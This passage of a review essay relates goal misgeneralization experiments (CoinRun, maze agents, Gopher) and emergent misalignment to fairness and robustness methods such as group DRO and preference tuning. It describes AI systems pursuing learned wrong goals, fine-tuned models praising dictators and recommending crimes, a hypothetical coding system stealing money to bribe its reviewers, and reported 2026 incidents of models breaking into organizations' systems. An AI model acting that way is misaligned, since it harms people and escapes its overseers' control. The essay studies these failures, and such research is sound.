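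Shah and colleagues' definition covers more systems than Langosco and colleagues' and also requires the model to be capable of the intended task. Suppose a robot trained to fetch a red cup from a kitchen table still goes to the table after someone has moved the cup to a shelf. If the robot could reach the shelf, both definitions apply. If its arm is too short, Langosco and colleagues' definition could still apply, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

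### CoinRun

The best-known experiment uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

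The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

The goals "go to the coin" and "go right" had led to the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. When they changed 2% of levels, the agents went for the coin far more often, and changing more levels increased this further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to train agents that also found coins elsewhere.

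Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned to go right or to go to the wall, by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. So two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the rewarded goal, the coin.

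Other games produced similar results. In one, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, though they could use only half of the keys. In another game, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers intended, because the training data favoured neither shape nor colour.

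Shah and colleagues also give an example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They instructed it to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables, and showed it ten dialogues in which the computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked for two values before it answered. Gopher then handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, as the computer had done in all ten examples.

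### CoinRun beside Waterbirds

CoinRun resembles the Waterbirds data set, where a network can classify most training photographs using either the bird or the background. In both cases, two rules fit the training data about equally well, and the learned rule fails when the two give different results. Training on examples where they give different results helps in both cases. Waterbirds includes a few such examples from the start, whereas the original CoinRun levels had none. Reweighting those levels therefore could not have helped, although changing a few of them did.

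Langosco and colleagues compare their results to spurious correlations, and suggest that methods for learning relations that hold in every environment might reduce goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues list known failures of image classifiers as examples of goal misgeneralization. One is a pneumonia detection model that was more likely to report the disease in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. They describe its misgeneralized goal as detecting the hospital. By the same reasoning, the Waterbirds network has the goal of detecting water, and much of the benchmark research on subpopulation shift is about goal misgeneralization. The description is consistent, but for a classifier it adds little to saying that the model used the wrong cue.

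The concept of goal misgeneralization is more useful when a system acts over many steps, because skill can then make the outcome worse. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalised for each wrong visit. During training, it was often accompanied by a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers introduced a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost very little reward.

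A better image network usually helps on Waterbirds, where larger pretraining datasets raised worst-group accuracy, but an agent that became better at running and jumping would still miss the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes this argument for an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that predicts how much reward the result will bring. Improving the first model usually makes the agent more competent in new situations. But if the second is systematically wrong, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong result. Methods that usually improve generalization may therefore be "ineffective or harmful" under goal misgeneralization.

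Ngo and colleagues don't experimentally test this argument about how such an agent works. The argument is strongest against methods that make an agent more skilled without providing any information about which goal is right. It is weaker against adding varied training data, a common way to improve generalization, which worked in CoinRun because the new levels showed that reward depended on the coin.

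### Whether the agents have goals at all

*Institutional AI* (2026) called studies such as CoinRun the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". This is a strong interpretation of CoinRun, in which a video game agent runs to the right. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, had already objected that such experiments show only behaviour, so researchers could not see what goal a system had learned, or whether it had learned one at all. In an interview with Hadshar, Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the Shah paper, described the term "maybe more as a shorthand" and said the system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

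Hadshar raised two other doubts. The first was that all the examples came from demonstrations, often with crude differences between training and test, and none had caused real harm. The second was that outside a game, a wrong goal may look like incompetence. A skin cancer model that has learned to rely on rulers in photographs will do badly on varied patients, so a hospital would be unlikely to use it. Anthropic's 2026 incidents weaken the first doubt because the models broke into real organizations' systems, but the models were still working on their assigned task.

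Hadshar also reports the reply that the inner workings may not matter, because a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition and is enough to establish that the CoinRun agents failed. It is less satisfactory for predicting what an agent will do next, because a habit and a goal can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. An agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck in a dead end, while one trying to reach the right-hand end would turn back and look for another route.

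The maze experiments are better evidence than CoinRun on this point. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored the cheese and found its way to the corner. The route to a corner of a maze often leads away from it first, so a habit of moving up and right would not be enough. The agent can reasonably be said to have had the corner as its goal, in the limited sense that it could reach the corner by many routes. The experiment gives no evidence of anything more elaborate, such as planning ahead or concealing aims. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate a learned process that searches for ways to achieve an objective.

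### Searching for the levels that matter

Two percent of levels was enough in CoinRun, but the share needed varies between games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three simple grid games based on the earlier games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese, usually in the corner of a maze. With standard training, the agents kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and it was enough to place it off the dish in about 1% of the training mazes.

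They explain why rare levels can have little effect. Suppose an agent's score in each maze runs from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. The average score of an agent that always goes to the corner is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can produce this agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the largest regret instead. An agent's regret in a maze is the best score any agent could get there, minus the score it gets. In training, an adversary looks for mazes where regret is high and presents them more often. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can fill the training set with mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. They prove that an agent within a small distance *ε* of the optimum for this objective is also within *ε* of the best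 possible score on any mixture of the available mazes.

This has the same structure as DRO, but uses regret in place of loss. The substitution matters when some levels are impossible. If walls cut off the cheese, every agent scores 0, so every agent has the same worst score, and a method that uses only that score can't favor agents that look for cheese. Regret in that maze is zero because no agent could have done better.

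The proof assumes ideal training, and the experimental results were more mixed. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere, and some worked with fewer. But an agent's regret depends on the best possible score, which a practical method has to estimate from the best score seen so far. In the game with keys and chests, high scores on the important levels were unlikely to occur by chance, so the estimates were poor, and the most flexible regret-based method did worse than standard training. When the researchers supplied the true best scores, the same method worked in all three games for every non-zero share of important levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

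Unlike group DRO, minimax regret does not require anyone to suspect the false goal in advance, because the adversary searches for the revealing examples. But the adversary can only find situations that the training environment can produce, and the reward in those situations must be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that research on spurious correlations makes similar assumptions. Both conditions are easy to meet in a video game. To meet them for an assistant that works on the internet, a developer would need a simulator that covers the dangerous situations and a reliable way to score the assistant's behavior in them.

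Another method uses a language model to predict how an agent might misgeneralize. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, paused the training of a maze agent after two thirds of the planned steps, showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its runs, and asked how the agent might fail in other settings. 80% of the answers mentioned that the training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, used GPT-4 to choose between the runs in about 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on those choices. They used this reward model to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

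The agent found the cheese in new mazes more often in seven of the settings tested and did about as well as before in three others. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, though it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. A supervisor may therefore be able to correct an agent that is better at the task than the supervisor is. But the method did not help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place. GPT-4 had also listed other possible weaknesses, such as larger mazes and moving walls, and the researchers chose which one to pursue. In a less familiar environment, they might not have known which warning was important.

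### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The newest evidence comes from language models retrained on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues retrained a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, a behavior researchers call emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

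Retraining can also make larger models misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Retraining it on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Changing its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%.

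The control with the security course suggests an explanation in which two rules fit the same data. A helpful teacher would write flawed code if the user asked for it, and a malicious assistant would write it even if the user did not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports evidence that a broad character of this kind already exists in the model before retraining, as a small set of directions in its internal activity. When the researchers blocked these directions during retraining, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they strengthened them in a model that had not been retrained, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. This partly answers Hadshar's complaint that researchers can observe only behaviour, although a persona is different from a goal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found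 that a model's internal activity before retraining helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly.

Rao and colleagues are more sceptical. They retrained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparent resistance disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the internal signs of a sudden change reported in earlier research did not consistently match the model's behaviour. Their main results concern one model and one kind of data, so they are a stronger warning about careless controls than about emergent misalignment in general.

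*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen training data sets, and finds that two models with the same overall rate of misbehavior, the usual measure, can misbehave in quite different ways.

Emergent misalignment involves unexpected generalization to unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't fit the definition of goal misgeneralization well. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agents learned the wrong goal from it. In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers deliberately trained the models on bad behaviour and were surprised by how far it spread.

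### Where talk of goals is needed

Most of the failures in these experiments can be explained without mentioning goals. An attack on a photograph succeeds because the decision boundary lies too close to it, and the gap between cars and cats comes from where adversarial training puts that boundary. The pneumonia model relied on a cue that varied between hospitals. Gopher's unnecessary question continued a pattern from ten examples. Even the CoinRun failure can be explained by the agents having learned that moving right leads to reward.

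Describing behaviour in terms of goals is more useful for the maze agent and the agent that followed a misleading partner. The goal "go to the corner" predicts the maze agent's path even through mazes with quite different walls. In both cases, someone who knew the goal could predict both that the agent would fail and where it would end up. Emergent misalignment seems to call for a third kind of description, in terms of character or disposition. The experiments mostly score answers to separate questions, so they give little evidence that the model is pursuing a goal over time.

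To describe the cases that worry safety researchers most, we would need to speak of goals in a much stronger sense. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that is rewarded in training when people accept its code. It learns to pursue acceptance itself, and eventually steals money to bribe the people who decide whether to accept the code. Such a system would change its methods completely while keeping the same aim, and we could not predict its new methods from a list of misleading cues. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

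## Attempts to carry methods from one field to the other

The CoinRun and Waterbirds problems are similar enough that a remedy for one might work for the other, and several researchers have tried such transfers. Exchange was easiest between fairness and domain generalization, where researchers in both fields start by dividing data into parts, such as demographic groups or hospitals. The most active exchange between fairness and AI safety concerns tuning language models on human preferences.

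### Groups inferred from a model's mistakes

IRM and group DRO require a label for the environment or group each training example belongs to. Fairness researchers had often worked without such labels, because companies may be unable or forbidden to record race or gender. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, brought this line of fairness research to domain generalization. They treat demographic groups and environments as mathematically equivalent, and use an ordinary model's mistakes to divide the data.

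The method first trains a reference model with ERM. It then holds that model fixed and splits the training examples into two environments so that the same model output goes with very different labels in each. Finally, it trains a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO, using the inferred environments in place of real ones.

Suppose the reference model for Waterbirds uses only the background. It gives the same output for all 3,554 training images with a land background, of which 3,498 show landbirds and 56 show waterbirds. The division that most exposes this reliance on the background puts these landbirds in one environment and the waterbirds in the other. Land backgrounds then always appear with landbirds in the first environment and with waterbirds in the second, so a model that relies on the background can't do well in both. The division in the actual experiment was less clean, but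 it put most birds on atypical backgrounds in the same environment.

The table compares the method with ERM and with training on the correct labels. For Colored MNIST, these labels are the data set's own environments and the scores are accuracies on the test domain. For the other two data sets, the labels are the true groups and the scores are worst-group accuracies.

| | ERM | Inferred environments | Correct labels |
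|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the method recovered roughly two thirds to three quarters of the benefit of having labels. On Colored MNIST it did slightly better than training with the labels, though the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. This may be because colour predicted the answer fairly well in both original environments, so they differed less from each other than the inferred ones did.

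Creager and colleagues also altered the Adult census data so that race and sex together predicted income in training, but the relationship was reversed in the test data. ERM's test accuracy was 31.1%. A fairness method that gives more weight to badly predicted examples, without using demographic labels, reached 61.3%, and environment inference reached 78.8%.

This approach depends on the reference model relying on the spurious cue. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are deliberately wrong, which makes colour a better predictor than shape in the training data, so ERM learns colour. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, ERM learned shape instead. The inferred environments then made shape look unreliable, and the new model learned to avoid it, even though shape was the cue it should have used. A developer who doesn't know which cue is spurious can't easily tell these cases apart.

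On CivilComments, the researchers chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The method therefore still needed some data with group labels, though not in the training set.

Researchers in both fields took up the work. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) uses the method to supply missing environments when training data arrive in stages. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists it among methods for handling changes in the relation between group and outcome. The fairness and justice chapter of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) summarizes the paper under its earlier title, "Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization".

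In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) seek a single predictor that is both multicalibrated and accurate in environments absent from training. They discard any set of features whose spread, or whose relation to the outcome, differs between the training environments, then choose the most accurate predictor that uses the remaining features. Their guarantee holds only if every feature that is unstable in some environment is also unstable across the training environments. A new hospital whose scanner differs in a way that no earlier scanner did would violate this condition. They tested the method on synthetic data and handwritten digits, so support for the fairness claim is still mainly theoretical.

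### Individual fairness and domain adaptation

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Formally, the predictions for two people may differ by at most a constant times the distance between the two people, and someone has to define that distance. For a model that guesses occupations from biographies, two biographies that differ only in names and pronouns should be almost no distance apart, so a model that changes its answer from "attorney" to "paralegal" when "he" becomes "she" violates the requirement.

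Domain adaptation means fitting a model to a new setting from which developers have inputs but no correct answers. In *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) worked out when methods for domain adaptation also achieve individual fairness, and when methods for individual fairness also achieve domain adaptation.

Enforcing individual fairness helps in a new domain under three main conditions. The shift must be a covariate shift, although an extension of the theorem relaxes this. The available models must include one that is both accurate on the old data and fair by the chosen distance. The true relation between inputs and answers must also be fair by that distance. The model can then extend what it learned about male attorneys to female attorneys, who were rare in training. When the third condition fails, as when sex matters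 for a diagnosis, enforcing fairness pushes the model towards wrong answers. New cases must also resemble some of the old ones for the model to extend what it learned.

In the other direction, Mukherjee and colleagues treat men's and women's data as two domains and apply a domain adaptation method that makes them look alike. They prove that this produces individual fairness when each person's recorded features are the sum of three independent parts: relevant qualities, a fixed amount that depends on sex, and noise. The two domains then differ systematically only in the fixed amount, so any linear transformation that gives them the same distribution must remove it. The proof fails if relevant qualities are distributed differently between the sexes in the data, because the transformation might then remove some of those qualities too.

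The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. On biographies, the researchers took the lower of the two sexes' accuracies for each occupation and averaged over occupations. ERM scored 77.9%, and three fairness methods scored between 79.9% and 80.2%. A fourth, one of the two that the theory covers, also had unlabelled data from the new domain but scored 77.6%, no better than ERM. When domain adaptation methods were applied to fairness, the best one made predictions more consistent when names, pronouns or identity words changed, but less so than a method designed for individual fairness. However, users of the domain adaptation method only had to split the data by sex or by whether a comment mentioned an identity, and did not have to define a distance between people.

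The second data set in these experiments was CivilComments, a collection of online comments that fairness researchers know as Toxicity. Both communities had used it for years but measured different things. Mukherjee and colleagues note that domain generalization researchers usually report accuracy on the worst group, whereas individual fairness researchers report how often predictions stay the same when an identity word is swapped.

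### A limit on the chance of harm

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas and colleagues (2019) treated discrimination and dangerous behaviour as the same kind of problem. They proposed that users of a learning algorithm should be able to define what the resulting system must not do, and to limit the probability that the algorithm returns a system that does it. They called algorithms with this property Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. They applied such algorithms to predicting students' grades without discriminating by gender, and to adjusting insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients without causing more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

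A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two. It uses the first part to find a promising model and the second to test whether the model obeys the constraint. The test calculates an upper bound on the unwanted behaviour that holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose a lender requires that the approval rate for women be at most 5 percentage points below the rate for men. On 1,000 test cases of each sex, a model approves about half of the applicants, and the measured gap is 2 points. The true gap could easily be larger, and its 95% upper bound is about 5.7 points, so the algorithm does not return the model. If the measured gap were still 2 points on 10,000 cases of each sex, the bound would be about 3.2 points and the model would pass. Group DRO, by contrast,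 always returns a model, even one that performs very badly on the worst group.

The guarantee holds only if the test data resemble the data in use. Giguere and colleagues (2022) extended it to demographic shift, their term for subpopulation shift between demographic groups. Suppose the gap between men and women is 2 points among the lender's younger applicants and 12 points among its older ones, with equal numbers of each sex at every age. If a tenth of applicants are older, the overall gap is 3 points. If that share rises to two fifths, the gap is 6 points, and a model that passed the original test now breaks the rule. The extension tests the model on the new proportions or, if developers know only a range, on the worst proportions within it. It uses the same arithmetic as the two-group example and adds a confidence bound. Developers must supply the proportions or the range, and must assume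 that nothing changes within each age group.

The same test works for any behaviour that developers can measure, so it could cover both grades and insulin. It is harder to use for rare catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that a system takes a disastrous action less than once in 100,000 cases, developers would need about 300,000 test cases with no disastrous action, all drawn from the situations the system will face. They would also need a reliable way to recognize the disastrous action.

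Fairness researchers noticed the extension. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists it as one of only two studies devoted to demographic shift alone. The survey groups methods into six families, and the extension fits none of them. Researchers who later tried to make language models serve different groups built instead on group DRO and theories of collective choice. Their methods did not include a separate test that could stop them from releasing a model.

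### Worst-group training on human preferences

Developers tune language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's choices between pairs of answers. They first fit a reward model to these choices, which scores answers so that a larger gap between two scores means people are more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If most of the comparisons come from one group, the reward model mainly learns that group's preferences, just as ERM mainly fits the majority.

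*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a single reward model predicted the choices of two groups of simulated users who wanted different kinds of answers. When the groups were equal in size, the model was 66.8% accurate for the first group and 70.4% for the second. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

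Worst-group training addresses this in four steps:

1. Separate the preference data by group.
2. Estimate how well the current model serves each group.
3. Give more weight to the group it serves worst.
4. Update the model with these weights, and return to step 2.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't need labelled groups. They start with several reward models, assign each user to the one that best explains that user's choices, retrain each model on its own users, and repeat. With two groups of simulated users, four rounds were enough to sort everyone correctly. In step 3, all the weight goes to the group with the lowest expected reward. They justify this with the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which has the same aim as the principle Hashimoto and colleagues took from Rawls.

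The main test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups whose members GPT-4 simulated. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's, first by group A's standards and then by group B's. The ratios are of group A to group B in the data for the single reward model.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
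|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With the 10:1 mixture, tuning gave group B worse answers than the untuned model did. MaxMin avoided this, but its reward models seem to have been trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. In that column, MaxMin's advantage for group B is 8, 2 and 3 points. The test had only 50 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

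An earlier test with GPT-2 showed a clearer improvement, but on an easier problem. The majority wanted film reviews with a positive tone and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups. Worst-group training gives much less satisfying results when one group objects to what the other wants, because a single model can then only compromise.

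*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) carried group DRO over more directly. It builds on direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to make preferred answers more likely. Each group's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated losses, adjusted for group size. For example, if two groups start with equal weights and their accumulated losses, multiplied by the step size, reach 0.5 and 0.9, their weights become about 40% and 60%, so the next updates give more weight to the second group.

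They tested a variant of this on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the one most people in that country had chosen, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other options. The method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps in loss between countries. The model did worst on the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries. Japan had the most data, so in that case collecting more answers from the worst-served group would have been the wrong remedy.

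Experiments on synthetic data support the same conclusion. When the groups differed only in size, weighting the small group more heavily came closer to matching the robust method. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, reweighting by size had no effect, while the robust method still helped. Ramesh and colleagues say that the robust method offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

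Group DRO's objective carried over to preference data unchanged, but its inputs became harder to obtain. Ramesh and colleagues include the group's name in the prompt, so their method needs to know each user's group even after training, which group DRO does not. Their method and MaxMin-RLHF also need a way to compare how well they serve different groups. The reward models in MaxMin-RLHF learn only from differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score for one group would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst-off, so developers must first put the scores on a common scale. Losses already have a common scale but can mislead in another way. If a group's members are evenly split on every question, its average loss can't fall below about 0.69, however good the model is, and training may keep raising the group's weight to no effect.

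### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work on preference tuning has tried to fix some of these weaknesses. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as one of two standard approaches to diverse preferences, both with notable practical limitations. It proposes a method that combines preferences after the main training and requires less computation.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses the problem of comparing groups by measuring each group against the best result that any fixed mixture of answers could achieve for it. A group that is hard to please therefore doesn't dominate training, just as mazes in which no agent could reach the cheese had no influence on minimax-regret training. The guarantee covers every group at once, including overlapping ones, so it also protects groups that are not the worst-off. It needs only one comparison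 per user, but it needs more users as the smallest group becomes rarer.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated the comparisons. On average, the best single mixture of coffees would have given the worst-served group 1.08 times the satisfaction it got from this method, and 1.28 times what it got from a standard method that ignores groups. The group therefore got about 93% of that benchmark instead of 78%. Part of the gain presumably comes from serving different coffees to different people. The guarantee also weakens as people's choices become more consistent, because someone who always picks the same coffee reveals which one they like but not how much they like it.

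Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, train models to withstand changes in the mix of groups, in what users ask, and in which answers users prefer. To protect against changes in what users ask, the method alters the model's internal representation of each prompt in the most damaging direction, as adversarial training does with pixels. If developers set the second and third protections to zero, the method reduces to a form of group DRO. Developers must supply group labels and choose a separate radius for each kind of shift. The proven rate of convergence is slow, since halving the error bound takes about sixteen times as much data from the smallest group. Jian and Yang present the work as a contribution to safe deployment, and cite Sagawa and colleagues and the two preference-tuning papers of 2024.

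Other citations also suggest that alignment researchers took up the work. *DARC* (2026), which concerns disagreement between users, cites Ramesh and colleagues, and *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) cites the original group DRO paper. But some work on robust preference tuning no longer uses groups. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) protects against errors in how annotators or reward models rank answers, regardless of who the annotators are.

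In these papers, alignment means fitting a model to people's preferences. A model fitted this way could still misgeneralize its goals in situations that none of the comparisons covered. Ramesh and colleagues suggest grouping requests by type, with harmful requests as one group, so that training would concentrate on the type the model handled worst. But their main experiments cover only synthetic groups and the five countries.

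## What published research agendas asked for

Most transfers between the fields began when a few researchers noticed that two problems had the same form. A research agenda, which sets out problems for others to work on, could have turned such observations into a shared programme. Agendas are good evidence of what their authors wanted and where they drew the boundaries of their field, but weak evidence of what anyone did afterwards.

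### Distributional change in the 2016 agenda

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues discuss accidents, which they define as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Designers may choose the wrong objective, or a good objective that takes too many resources to check often. They may also choose the right objective but train the system on too little data or badly chosen data. Amodei and colleagues place distributional shift in this last category.

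*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that a model given new kinds of data should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human help. Amodei and colleagues were particularly worried about silent failures. Some of them had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and found that the systems did badly on noisy speech but were still highly confident in their wrong answers. If a medical model is wrong but confident, nobody sends the case to a doctor to check.

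Amodei and colleagues review several remedies, starting with reweighting training examples to correct for known changes in proportions. If the old and new data are far apart, a few examples get enormous weights and the result becomes unreliable. Reweighting also assumes covariate shift, which developers can't test without the correct answers for the new data, and they usually lack those. Amodei and colleagues consider this a safety problem in itself, because developers would get no warning if the assumption were false.

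Another remedy is to estimate a model's error rate without knowing any correct answers. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions, are equally accurate, and make their mistakes independently. If each errs 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If agreement falls to 58% on new data, and the models still do better than guessing, each must now be wrong 30% of the time. However, two speech recognizers trained on similar recordings may make the same mistakes on an accent. They would then keep agreeing, and the method would underestimate the error rate for the speakers they transcribe worst.

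Amodei and colleagues propose an experiment that also concerns speech. Researchers would train a speech recognizer on a standard data set so that its confidence was accurate on other kinds of recordings, such as noisy and accented speech, without harming its performance on the original kind. Amodei and colleagues say that it need not transcribe the other recordings well.

A system could therefore pass this test and still be unfair. Suppose it gets 5% of words wrong for most speakers and 30% wrong for speakers with a strong accent, and its stated confidence is accurate for both groups. If it asks people to repeat whatever it misheard, speakers with the accent will have to repeat themselves six times as often. A safety researcher could see those requests as the system working properly, and a fairness researcher could see them as the harm. The experiment still comes close to a problem the two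 fields share, because both could use a reliable estimate of error for people with no labelled recordings.

Near the end of the agenda, Amodei and colleagues listed related problems, including fairness and security. They described fairness as making sure that systems don't discriminate, and security as concerning what a malicious adversary can do to a system. They expected a "fruitful intersection" between these topics and their own, but didn't say where it would lie. They said they strongly supported work on fairness but left it out because they were writing about a different class of problem. They may not have thought of the accented-speech experiment as a fairness question, but this is unclear from the text.

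### Rare events and adversaries in the 2021 agenda

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, helped write a successor five years later. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which AI operates. Its robustness problems concern extreme events and deliberate attacks.

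Hendrycks and colleagues used stop signs as one example of a familiar thing with many rare variants. A car may meet a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and it should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Cars trained on petabytes of driving data still failed in rare road situations, so the researchers concluded that more data of the usual kind would not be enough. They asked for benchmarks with unusual and extreme shifts, and preferred shifts that greatly reduce accuracy over mild ones.

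The agenda also asked for robustness research to move beyond classification to what it calls competent errors, such as when a digital assistant knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. It treats these errors, which are close to goal misgeneralization, as part of robustness. Adversarial robustness is also linked to alignment. If developers train an agent to maximize a learned estimate of what people want, the agent has an incentive to find the estimate's mistakes, much as an attacker looks for mistakes in a classifier.

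The rare cases in this agenda are events, not groups of people. A group that makes up a tenth of a service's users is not rare in this sense, and a service that works badly for them every day is hardly an unforeseen catastrophe. Fairness appears in two other places. Hendrycks and colleagues list it among related areas that they strongly support but leave out "for purposes of scope", and they name it, with wellbeing, as one of the values that future systems should learn. Learning that value is different from having equal error rates across groups, since a system could learn a great deal about what people consider fair and still fail to recognize some of those people's speech.

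They give scope as their only reason for leaving fairness out. But they also say that they emphasize long-term and long-tail risks, and focus on problems that greater capabilities will make worse or that are likely to become harder for other reasons. It is reasonable to infer that unequal error rates, already common and well documented, did not seem to meet that standard. They did warn that advanced machine learning might sharply increase inequality.

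### What a worst-group loss leaves out

Fairness researchers were meanwhile debating whether their own technical work addressed the right problem. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticized the general method of fair machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describing themselves as "scholars who have been invested in doing this work". They argued that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and workplaces, and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a property of the software used there.

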